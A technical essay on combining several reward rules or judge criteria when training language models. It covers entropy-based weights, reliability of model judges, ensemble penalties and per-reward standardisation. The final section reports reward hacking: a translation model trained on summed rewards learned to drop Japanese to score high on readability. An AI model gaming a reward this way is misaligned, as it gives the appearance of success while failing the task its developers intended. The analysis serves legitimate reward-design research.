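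In the two-rule example with normally distributed scores, the narrow rule provides 0.50 bits of information. The wide rule provides 1.16 bits if its extra spread is signal and 0.16 bits if it is noise, although $H(X)$ is the same in both cases.

The usual argument for entropy weights relies on $H(X)$ alone, as if noise were absent or equal for every criterion. (Share entropy differs from $H(X)$, but the argument is about spread, which $H(X)$ loosely follows.) ENCORE penalises $H(X)$. This favours the more informative rules only if a rule with one more bit of rating entropy has more than one extra bit of noise.

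The preprint's theorem treats a high-entropy rule as random guessing, which in effect assumes that $H(X|Q)$ is high. A high $H(X)$ is not enough to show this, since B has the highest entropy that ten ratings can have and contains no noise.

ENCORE's convention also has to fail for rules with very low entropy, because a rule cannot provide more information than the entropy of its ratings. A has zero entropy and provides no information, and D provides at most 0.47 bits. A negative relation between entropy and accuracy can therefore hold among rules whose ratings vary moderately or widely, but it cannot extend to rules whose ratings are constant.

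Mutual information does not directly give a weight, either. Multiplying all of a rule's ratings by ten does not change their mutual information with quality, but the rule's weight should then be a tenth as large.

An analyst also cannot calculate it from one rating per response. On average, a randomly shuffled rule such as C carries no information about quality. But each level of quality occurs only once in the table, with one rating, so a direct calculation would give a remaining entropy of zero and credit C with 3.32 bits, the same as B. This would happen even if the analyst knew the true quality of all ten responses.

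*RAR^2* makes a related point about pass-or-fail verdicts. If $p_i$ is the probability that the judge passes response $i$, the variance of a single verdict $v$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)].$$

The first part comes from stable differences between responses and the second from the judge's inconsistency. Suppose a judge always passes half of the responses and always fails the other half. The variance is 0.25, all of it from stable differences. A judge who tosses a coin for every response also produces a variance of 0.25, but all of it is noise. As with numerical scores, telling these cases apart requires repeated verdicts on the same responses.

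Such noise is common. In the training runs on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the researchers classified more than 40% of the criterion signals as unstable.

### Inverse-variance weighting and Fisher's discriminant

If every rule has the same signal, the best weights are proportional to $1/s_k^2$. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting and use it to combine measurements of one quantity. For example, if two kitchen scales have errors with standard deviations of 1 gram and 2 grams, their readings should get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.89 grams, compared with 1.12 grams for a simple average and 1 gram for the better scale alone.

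ENCORE is close to a mild form of inverse-variance weighting. When ratings have the same shape of distribution on a fine scale, their entropy rises with the logarithm of the standard deviation, so the ENCORE weight is proportional to the standard deviation raised to the power $-1/\tau$. At a temperature of 0.5, the weight is proportional to one over the variance. At the default temperature of 2, a rule with four times the variance of another gets 71% of the other rule's weight, compared with 25% under inverse-variance weighting.

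However, inverse-variance weighting penalises noise, while ENCORE penalises all variation, including the signal. The two methods rank the rules in the same order when the signal is the same for each rule, because any difference in the variance of their ratings then comes from noise.

Fisher's discriminant, from the 1930s, separates two groups, such as chosen and rejected responses. When the rules are independent within each group, the best weight for a rule is the difference between its average ratings in the two groups, divided by the variance of its ratings within the groups. This is $a_k/s_k^2$ again, with the difference in averages in place of the signal. A developer with preference pairs can estimate both the difference and the variance.

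It is important to divide by the variance within the groups and not by the overall variance, which also contains the signal. In the two-rule example with extra signal, the overall variance would give the wider rule a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.67. (Using the full table of overall variances and covariances avoids the mistake, because the covariances between rules correct for the signal.)

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive a formula of the same form for a judge that adds up verdicts on separate criteria. They assume that each criterion favours the better response on average, by an amount $\mu_k$, and that the noise has a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The probability that the total favours the wrong response is then at most

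$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right).$$

The numerator contains the signal and the denominator contains the noise. A useless criterion such as C adds only to the denominator, so giving it any weight makes the bound worse.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues point out that estimating $\mu$ requires preference labels, which developers often lack for open-ended tasks, but that developers can estimate the covariance from unlabelled scores. They therefore "whiten" the scores, rescaling and recombining them so that they have equal variance and no correlation, and then add them with equal weights. If the criteria are uncorrelated to begin with, each criterion's weight is one over its standard deviation. Every criterion gets equal influence, which is best when all of them have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

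Whitened weights did better than equal ones in all four comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, they raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 71.2% to 73.7% on a second benchmark, PPE. The PPE result is more convincing because JudgeBench had only 350 pairs, so its 3.3-point gain is about 12 pairs.

The choice of criteria mattered more than the weights. GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench without written criteria, 42.9% with criteria it wrote from the prompt alone, and 70.0% with equally weighted criteria that the researchers' procedure had refined. That procedure splits any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses satisfy, treating it as too broad to distinguish them. It also discards any criterion that favours a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's, because that criterion separates responses in the wrong direction.

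### Correlated noise

If one model rates a response on every rule, an error on one rule can come with errors on others. The best weights are then

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} a,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise and $a$ lists the signals. Suppose three rules have equal signal and equal noise, and the noise on the first two has a correlation of 0.8. These two deserve weights of 0.26 each, and the third deserves 0.47. The first two together count for little more than one rule, because they largely repeat each other's errors.

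Correlated noise also limits how much a developer can gain by adding rules. With $n$ equally good rules, each with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the noise on every pair, the best ratio for the total is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The ratio is 10 for ten rules with independent noise. If the correlation between their noise is 0.5, the ratio is 1.8 for ten rules and 1.96 for fifty, and it cannot exceed 2 however many rules are added. The same rater scored all ten rules in ENCORE, so their noise is unlikely to be independent.

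The formula can produce negative weights. If two rules have equal noise with a correlation of 0.8 and signals of 1 and 0.3, the second gets a negative weight, because subtracting it removes some of the error in the first. The negative weight may improve predictions, but in a safety reward it would give a language model a higher score for breaking the second rule. Developers have good reason to rule out negative weights even if that loses some accuracy.

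### When wide spread deserves more weight

Entropy weights make the most sense when the scores are accurate, the set of options is fixed and there is no outside target to predict. The prices of four cars, for instance, contain almost no measurement error, so a wide spread in price reflects real differences between the cars. A buyer choosing among those four also doesn't need weights that work on other cars.

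But a real difference in scores may still be unimportant, and Mukhametzyanov argues that setting weights always involves value judgments. Taken literally, the aim of separating the options as much as possible would also not lead to entropy weights. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the totals have the greatest variance when all the weight is on the criterion with the most widely spread scores.

A better justification is that rescaling can hide real differences in range. Suppose several flats have rents from €900 to €910 and commutes from 20 to 60 minutes. After max–min scaling, equal weights would make a €10 difference in rent count as much as a 40-minute difference in commute. A weight that rises with the original spread corrects this.

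The right size of the correction depends on the tenant. If a 1% difference in rent matters as much as a 1% difference in commuting time, each weight should be proportional to the criterion's range divided by its average, and the commute should get about 90 times the weight of the rent. Entropy weights calculated from the original figures are roughly proportional to the square of relative spread, so they would give the commute about 8,000 times the weight if the scores were similarly distributed. They correctly favour the commute for this tenant, but by far too much. Even favouring the commute depends on an assumption about preferences that we cannot confirm from the table of flats.

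Reinforcement learning gives another reason to treat spread as information, because a training method that compares several responses to one prompt learns nothing from a criterion on which they all score the same. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that the reward variance among sampled responses was 0.10 when all criteria were combined into one reward, compared with 0.20 for separate groups of criteria such as instruction following. The paper argues that lower variance weakens learning by making strong and mediocre responses harder to separate.

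A lower variance is not necessarily a loss. Averaging two uncorrelated scores with the same variance halves that variance, whether the scores are signal or noise. Many training methods also divide the rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which restores the spread. A model still learns nothing from a constant criterion, but this does not imply that it learns the most from the most variable one.

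Like POW3R, the DIVA method nonetheless gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled responses differ. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines discriminative power more strictly, as how well a criterion separates good responses from bad ones. The survey suggests measuring it by accuracy on preference data held back from training. B would pass this test and C would fail.

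### When wide spread deserves less weight

ENCORE's convention is reasonable when raters are noisy, every rule has a similar amount of signal, and there is a target to predict, such as human preferences. Rules with more varied ratings are then noisier, so penalising them moves the weights in the right direction.

The strong negative correlations between entropy and accuracy suggest that something like this was true of the ten rules Li and colleagues chose. The preprint also reports a correlation of −0.89 after adding ten more rules, with Llama3-8B-Instruct rating the responses in HH-RLHF. This is better evidence than the original ten rules alone, although all the ratings came from one model on a single dataset.

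The wording of the rules may explain part of the pattern. The appendix singles out one rule for its notably high entropy: "The response should condemn violence." Most requests have nothing to do with violence. A bread recipe neither encourages nor condemns it, so a rater could reasonably give the recipe a 1, a 0 or something in between. This variation would raise the rule's entropy without helping to predict which response people prefer. If that is the cause, rewording the rule or applying it only to relevant requests would be better than keeping it at a lower weight.

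### When neither convention works

Neither convention is reliable when rules differ in both signal and noise, as they probably do in most long lists of safety rules. Both accurate ratings of a common problem and confused ratings of a vague rule can be widely spread.

Ratings can also spread out because prompts differ. Suppose a rule gives every response 0.2 when the prompt is about violence and 1 otherwise. If half of the prompts are about violence, its ratings have the same entropy as a fair coin flip, but they never separate two responses to the same prompt. This variation is repeatable, but ENCORE pools ratings across prompts, so its entropy measure doesn't separate it from noise. Subtracting each prompt's average rating before measuring spread removes the problem.

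The model of a single underlying quality may also be wrong. A response can protect privacy and still give dangerous medical advice. In the experiments by Yazdani and colleagues, a response's verdicts on the other criteria had only a 65.8% chance of ranking a pass above a failure on a given criterion, compared with 50% for guessing. This weak prediction may come partly from noise and partly from criteria that measure separate qualities. A rule that measures a separate hazard can look like noise because its verdicts don't correlate with the others, and whether it deserves weight depends on how much the hazard matters.

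Reducing the noise can help more than finding the right weighting formula. In the *MatrixReward* experiments, Shen and colleagues also had the judge score each response separately instead of comparing responses in pairs. This lowered the trained model's benchmark average from 63.02 to 57.86, whereas switching from CRITIC to entropy weights lowered it by only 1.56 points. The paired comparisons took 112 calls to the judge for each group of eight responses, but a version that asked about all criteria at once took 28, and the model trained with it still averaged 62.23.

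## Measuring whether a rule's ratings can be trusted

The simplest way to separate signal from noise is to rate the same responses again. A response does not change between ratings, so any difference in its ratings comes from the rater. In the example below, a judge (here, a language model that grades responses) rated five responses twice on each of two rules.

| Response | Rule X, both ratings | Rule Y, both ratings |
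|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.9 |

Both columns contain the same ten numbers, so the entropy weight method and ENCORE would each give X and Y equal weights. But the judge's repeated ratings nearly match on X and often conflict on Y.

The noise variance is half the average squared difference between the two ratings, which is 0.004 for X and 0.068 for Y. The five response averages have variances of 0.0875 for X and 0.0475 for Y. Averaging two ratings halves the noise variance, so subtracting the remaining half leaves signal variances of 0.0855 and 0.0135. The reliability coefficient $R$ is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances, which is 0.0855/0.0895, or 0.96, for X and 0.0135/0.0815, or 0.17, for Y. If both rules measured the same quality,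 the formula for the best weights would give X more than 40 times the weight of Y. Five responses are far too few to justify such a ratio, but a developer with thousands of rated responses can easily have the judge rate a few hundred of them again.

Averaging several ratings raises reliability. The average of $n$ ratings has a reliability of

$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1+(n-1)R}.$$

Averaging five ratings would raise Y's reliability from 0.17 to 0.50, and reaching 0.9 would take 46 ratings. A judge that is already fairly consistent needs far fewer. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. Reliability was 0.75 for a single grade and 0.94 for the average of five.

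### Errors that repeat

Averaging removes only the errors that change from one rating to the next. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe an error that averaging would not remove. One of their criteria passes a medical answer only if it contains no follow-up questions to the user. When they tested the criterion on an answer that was nothing but a follow-up question, two judges from different companies passed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained correctly that the answer broke the requirement, but still returned the verdict "true".

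Comparing those two judges would have shown perfect agreement. Safety rules often have the same negative form ("should not stereotype"), so it is worth trying each on a few responses whose correct rating is obvious.

More generally, a model can score consistently and still judge poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92%, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. Disagreement among the nine human annotators cannot explain the low correlations, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another.

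A developer can make any judge look more consistent by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. This hides errors without correcting them, and it doesn't always produce identical scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found variation even at temperature zero with a fixed random seed.

Keeping the randomness and taking a majority vote seems to work better than turning the randomness off. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Compared with a single ordinary run, a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate, and turning the randomness off made each model slightly less accurate.

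### Other wordings and other judges

A judge may repeat its ratings faithfully and still rank the responses differently when someone rewords its instructions. Another model may rank them differently again. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how to include these differences in the reliability coefficient. For ratings averaged over $n_w$ wordings, $n_m$ models and $n_r$ runs of each combination, it is

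$$R = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma_m^2}{n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma_{wm}^2}{n_w n_m} + \dfrac{\sigma_r^2}{n_w n_m n_r}}.$$

Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the signal variance. The next three terms measure how much the order of the responses depends on the wording, the model, and particular combinations of the two. The last term, $\sigma_r^2$, is the variance between runs.

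Kishore illustrates the formula with simulated ratings whose five variances are 1.089, 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108. A single judge with fixed instructions has a consistency of 0.93 between runs, but its reliability is only 0.74 when differences between wordings and models also count as error.

| Wordings × models × runs | Ratings per response | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
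| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

In the table, four ratings from two models, each given two wordings, are better than five from one judge. Repeating one judge is a poor use of money when ratings vary more between models than within one model. Real judges may have quite different variances, so a developer can't use the table to decide how many models are needed.

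The formula leaves out constant differences in severity, since lowering all of a judge's ratings by 0.1 does not change the order of the responses. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), these differences were the largest source of variance by an order of magnitude on a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions. They don't affect the ranking when the same judges rate every response, but they can determine which of two responses scores higher if a strict judge rates one and a lenient judge rates the other.

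### How consistent model judges are

Studies of judges usually report Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa, which correct agreement for chance. Both are 1 when judges agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. The correction matters most when one verdict is very common. For example, two judges who each call 95% of responses safe at random will agree about 90% of the time.

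Agreement between runs of the same judge varies widely. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured alphas from 0.33 to 0.79 for the summaries and from 0.27 to 0.56 for choosing the better of two conversations. Newer models have done better on some tasks. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) used 18 counselling transcripts and found single-score reliabilities of 0.85 for GPT-5.5, 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.94 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

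The figure for a single human expert was 0.20. It measures agreement between different experts, while the models' figures measure agreement between runs of one model, so the difference does not show that the models were better judges.

Different models agree less with each other. Han and Kim used five judges from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and found alphas of 0.58 for news summaries, 0.38 for medical conversations and 0.66 for casual dialogue. When the same judge scored an item twice, the two scores differed in 0% to 25% of cases, depending on the judge and the dataset.

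The differences between criteria matter most for setting weights. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models answer six yes-or-no questions about each response. The table gives the alphas among the models for English responses.

| Question about the response | Violence and other overt harms | Regulated advice and automated decisions |
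|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Is it safe? | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The same six judges agree closely on whether a response refuses a violent request (0.90) but no better than chance on whether it is culturally sensitive (0.03). The column for overt harms covers only 56 queries, so small differences there mean little, but this gap is too large to ignore.

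The models agreed on whether advice was safe 74% of the time, yet the alpha was slightly below zero. Much of this disagreement is systematic. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of these responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while most of the other judges called them safe. The rule needs a more precise definition of "safe", because more ratings would not settle a disagreement about what it means.

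Rewording the responses changed the verdicts too. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues paraphrased each advice response in ten ways, individual judges' verdicts on whether it was safe had alphas between 0.08 and 0.65. But some of the paraphrases strengthened or weakened the recommendation, so a changed verdict was not always a mistake.

Narrow technical labels can also be hard to apply consistently. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) classified about 2.5 million outputs using one small judge with three versions of its instructions. All three versions agreed on 80% of the outputs labelled as compliance with the request, 62% of refusals and 33% of cases of "source isolation". The judge saw only the output, not the request, which probably made some labels harder to assign.

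Other studies report much better agreement. Five judges in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) had a kappa of 0.76 on yes-or-no safety questions, close to the 0.84 among three human annotators. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge and human annotators also had a kappa of 0.76 on 664 items. Published figures are therefore a poor guide to a new rule, and a developer needs to measure agreement on each rule with the judge and the kinds of prompts that will produce the training ratings.

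Agreement among the judges is also not enough to show that a rule's ratings can be trusted. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the criteria on which their judges disagreed most. For the news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement (alpha) by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts stayed about the same. The model had no information about how the experts interpreted the unclear criteria.

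### Dependence on the responses chosen

A reliability coefficient also depends on which responses the judge rates. Suppose a judge's noise variance is always 0.01. If the responses differ enough to give a signal variance of 0.09, the reliability is 0.9. If the responses are more similar and the signal variance is 0.01, the reliability is 0.5, although the judge is just as accurate.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that a common coefficient based on how well checklist items agree with each other can mislead about a judge's accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, yet the coefficient was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01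 to 0.68.

That coefficient needs only one rating per item, so it cannot separate the judge's errors from real differences between the answers. Zhu recommends checking the judge against known correct verdicts or varying its instructions. The check against known verdicts also showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. For a safety rule, a developer would want to know which error the judge tends to make.

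Reporting the noise variance beside the reliability coefficient helps, as does using responses as similar as those the reward model will compare. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) chose pairs of good responses, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and had two small OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. The order of the two responses varied at random, so some of these reversals may come from a preference for the first response.

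### Spread across an ensemble

Reward models can also disagree about a response, even when they learn from the same data. An ensemble is a set of reward models that a developer trains separately and uses together. The spread in their scores is easy to confuse with the other two kinds of spread.

| Spread across | What stays the same | What the spread contains |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | The rule | Real differences in quality, differences between prompts, and noise |
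| Repeated ratings | The rule and the response | The judge's inconsistency |
| Reward models in an ensemble | The response | Differences in what the models learned |

ENCORE uses the spread across responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, instead penalise the spread across five reward models, which they trained on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. If model $i$ gives response $y$ the reward $r_i(y)$, the final reward is

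$$r(y) = \overline{r}(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(r_i(y)\big),$$

where the bar means the average over the models and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three models give one response rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all give another 0.65. The first response has the higher average, 0.70, but its variance is 0.08. With $\lambda = 1$ its reward falls to 0.62, and the second response wins.

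This measures noise more directly than ENCORE does. All the models score the same response, so real differences in quality between responses cannot add to the variance. The penalty also applies to individual responses, whereas ENCORE lowers the weight of a whole rule, even on responses where its ratings are accurate.

Coste and colleagues tested the penalty using a larger reward model in place of human judgment, and they deliberately reversed a quarter of the training labels. As they chose the best from more responses, up to 12,500, ranking by the ensemble's average eventually led to worse choices, but the penalty prevented this.

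The models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong, because models trained on the same labels can all learn the same mistake. When that happens, the penalty for disagreement disappears. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance estimated from $K$ models has a relative error of about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. This is 71% for five models, and lowering it to 20% would take 51 models.

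Adding 10 to all of one model's rewards would raise the variance between models without changing any comparison between responses. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) accounted for such shifts by measuring how much the difference in reward between an accepted and a rejected response varied across ten reward models. The differences also varied, so constant shifts did not explain all the disagreement. A developer could test each rule the same way by training a multi-head reward model several times and comparing each head's reward differences across the runs.

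### Spread between prompts

Repeating the ratings shows whether a rule is consistent, but not whether it helps choose between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a violence rule always gives 0.9 to answers to cooking prompts and 0.3 to answers to crime prompts. Its reliability is 1 because repeated ratings always agree, yet it can't affect any comparison because both answers to a prompt get the same rating.

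The total variance has two parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{variance of the prompt averages} + \text{average variance within prompts}.$$

The first part cancels when a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. The reliability that matters for these comparisons is therefore

$$R_{\text{within}} = \frac{\text{variance within prompts} - \text{noise variance}}{\text{variance within prompts}}.$$

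For example, suppose a rule's ratings have a variance of 0.08 between prompts and 0.02 within them, and noise accounts for 0.012 of the within-prompt variance. The rule's reliability is (0.10 − 0.012)/0.10, or 0.88, across all responses, but only 0.008/0.02, or 0.40, within prompts. A developer who calculated only the first figure would greatly overestimate how reliably the rule compares responses to the same prompt.

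With two responses per prompt, the variance within prompts is half the average squared difference between their ratings. ENCORE's 70,000 pairs contain the data for this calculation. But estimating the noise requires repeated ratings of the same response, and *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* reports none.

### Rules that do not apply

ENCORE's rule that a response "should condemn violence" may have high entropy because the judge applied it to prompts unrelated to violence. A bread recipe satisfies the rule's title, "Non-Encouragement of Violence", but not the wording about condemning violence that the judge received. The judge also had to reply with only a number from 0 to 1, so it could not answer that the rule was irrelevant.

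Another of the ten rules is that a response "should promote cybersecurity measures", which also makes little sense for a recipe. Rating the responses again with a "not applicable" option would help test this explanation, because entropy should fall sharply if irrelevant prompts are the cause.

Irrelevant prompts can make a good rule look nearly worthless. Suppose a rule applies to 10% of prompts and always favours the right response there. On the other 90%, the judge's ratings are arbitrary and favour the right response half the time. The rule's overall accuracy is then 55%. If the judge could answer "not applicable", those irrelevant pairs could be left out, and the rule's accuracy on the rest would be 100%.

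To find unclear criteria, Han and Kim had their judges choose between "pass", "fail" and "not applicable", and left out the "not applicable" verdicts when they calculated disagreement. In a weighted sum, a developer can drop a rule for a prompt when it applies to neither response. Dropping it for only one response would be a mistake, because that response would miss points the other could still earn.

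Rules that forbid something don't usually need a "not applicable" option. A recipe that never mentions violence fully complies with "should not encourage violence" and should get a 1. Rewording a rule as a prohibition is often simpler than adding the option, but the reworded rule no longer rewards a response for condemning violence when it should. The judge may also apply "not applicable" inconsistently, so this verdict needs repeated ratings too.

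### Checking the ratings against human judgment

Even a consistent and relevant rule may not measure what its name suggests. The usual check is whether its scores predict human preferences. In the audit of ArmoRM, a head passed if it ranked at least 65% of the pairs correctly. Of the 19 heads, 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, but only readability passed on HH-RLHF, with 71%. On the 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, any score above about 53.5% is unlikely to be luck, so the heads for depth (61%), truthfulness (60%) and honesty (57%) also did better than chance.

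Several heads did worse than chance, including verbosity at 39% and complexity at 38%, but their scores could still be accurate. If annotators tend to prefer the shorter response, a head that measures length perfectly will usually give the rejected response the higher score.

HelpSteer2 allowed a fairer test because human annotators had rated each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The audit selected pairs that differed clearly on one of these qualities and little on the rest. On such pairs, the verbosity head was right 95% of the time and the complexity head 86%, although the complexity figure comes from only 35 pairs.

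The labels were less trustworthy for broader qualities. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety head was right more often (71%) than the helpfulness head (67%). The safety and honesty heads had a correlation of 0.86 across responses, so raising the weight of one would largely amount to raising the weight of the other.

The safety head's accuracy also varied within RewardBench. It was 95% on requests for offensive content and 60% on the Do Not Answer questions, where most of ENCORE's gain occurred. A single overall accuracy can hide differences this large, so a developer should calculate accuracy separately for each kind of request the reward model will handle.

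## Putting the scores on a common scale

Two rules with trustworthy ratings and equal weights can still have very unequal influence on the total score. Suppose one rule's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the other's have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the rules are uncorrelated, each rule's influence is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$, its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. The first rule therefore has six times the influence of the second and accounts for 97% of the variance of the total.

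The next table shows how different weights affect this gap, assuming that both rules have the same mean and, for ENCORE, that their ratings have distributions of the same shape on a fine scale.

| Weights | Weight ratio, wide to narrow | Influence ratio, wide to narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy weight method | about 36 | about 216 |
| Equal | 1 | 6 |
| ENCORE, default temperature | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Proportional to $1/\sigma_k$ | 0.17 | 1 |

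The entropy weight method adds to an advantage that the wide rule already had. ENCORE reduces that advantage, and would remove it at a temperature of 1, but in other cases it can increase a wide rule's advantage. If half the ratings on one rule are 0 and half are 1, while those on another are spread evenly over 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the wide rule has the lower entropy. ENCORE therefore gives it 1.2 times the weight of the narrow rule, which raises the influence ratio from 6.1 to 7.5.

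Standardising removes the gap directly. The developer subtracts each rule's mean from its scores and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_{ik} = \frac{x_{ik} - \bar{x}_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Every rule now has a standard deviation of 1, so the ratio of two uncorrelated rules' influence equals the ratio of their weights.

If the wide and narrow rules have a correlation of −0.5 and their raw scores get equal weights, the total has a correlation of −0.36 with the narrow rule. Responses that do better on the narrow rule then tend to get *lower* totals, even though its weight is positive. After standardising, equal weights give the total a correlation of 0.5 with each rule.

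### Stated and actual influence in published indexes

University league tables and country indexes have the same problem, and their publishers usually present the weights as statements of importance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared the stated weights of six indexes with the influence of each criterion. They defined influence as the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if the criterion were held fixed. When the relation between criterion and index is linear, this equals their squared correlation. For uncorrelated criteria it is

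$$S_k = \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}.$$

Their opening example is a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. Publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, so the formula gives publications 7/9 of the influence and the others 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others and calls them 1/49 as important as publications, but its own formula gives 1/7.)

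Standardising the three scores would make them equally influential only if they were uncorrelated. If teaching and administration were correlated at 0.7, each would have a squared correlation of 0.66 with the index, compared with 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications counted for about a third as much as teaching.

The 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement* shows how much a criterion's influence can differ from its weight. The last column gives each criterion's influence as a share of the total for all six.

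| Criterion | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Academics' opinions | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Employers' opinions | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Citations per faculty member | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Teacher–student ratio | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| International students | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| International staff | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The teacher–student ratio was the ranking's main measure of teaching. It had twice the weight of employers' opinions and well under half their influence.

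Negative correlations distorted the Sustainable Society Index more. It gave a weight of 2/7 each to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but holding resource use fixed would reduce the variance of the index by 64%, compared with 6% for sustainable world. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 67% and 9%.) By the paper's calculation, weights of 0.16 for resource use and 0.41 for sustainable world would have made them equally influential.

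In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 0.11 and income a weight of 0.33, yet their influence was 0.81 and 0.84. Paruolo and colleagues called such weights "little more than cosmetic" because all four criteria were strongly and positively correlated. This is a slight overstatement. Their measure of influence also includes whatever a criterion shares with the others, so a strongly correlated criterion would appear influential even with a weight of zero. The weights still matter for a country with high income and low school enrolment.

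For four of the six indexes, no set of positive weights would have produced the stated importance. The same could happen with overlapping safety rules, such as ArmoRM's safety and honesty heads, which have a correlation of 0.86. This is another reason to merge such rules.

### Several rewards in one training group

In reinforcement learning, unequal influence affects what a model learns. The usual way to train on groups of responses to the same prompt is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first and then normalise the total. If $R_i$ is the weighted total for response $i$, its advantage is

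$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Dividing by $\sigma_R$ rescales the total but doesn't change each reward's share of it. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when the group is large and the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. With equal weights, the correlation is 0.99 for the wide rule above and 0.16 for the narrow one.

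Their remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. They tested it on translation from English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, including how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred |
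|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With summed rewards, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to avoid Japanese altogether. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers trained the same model to translate into Chinese, the share of outputs in a language other than Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

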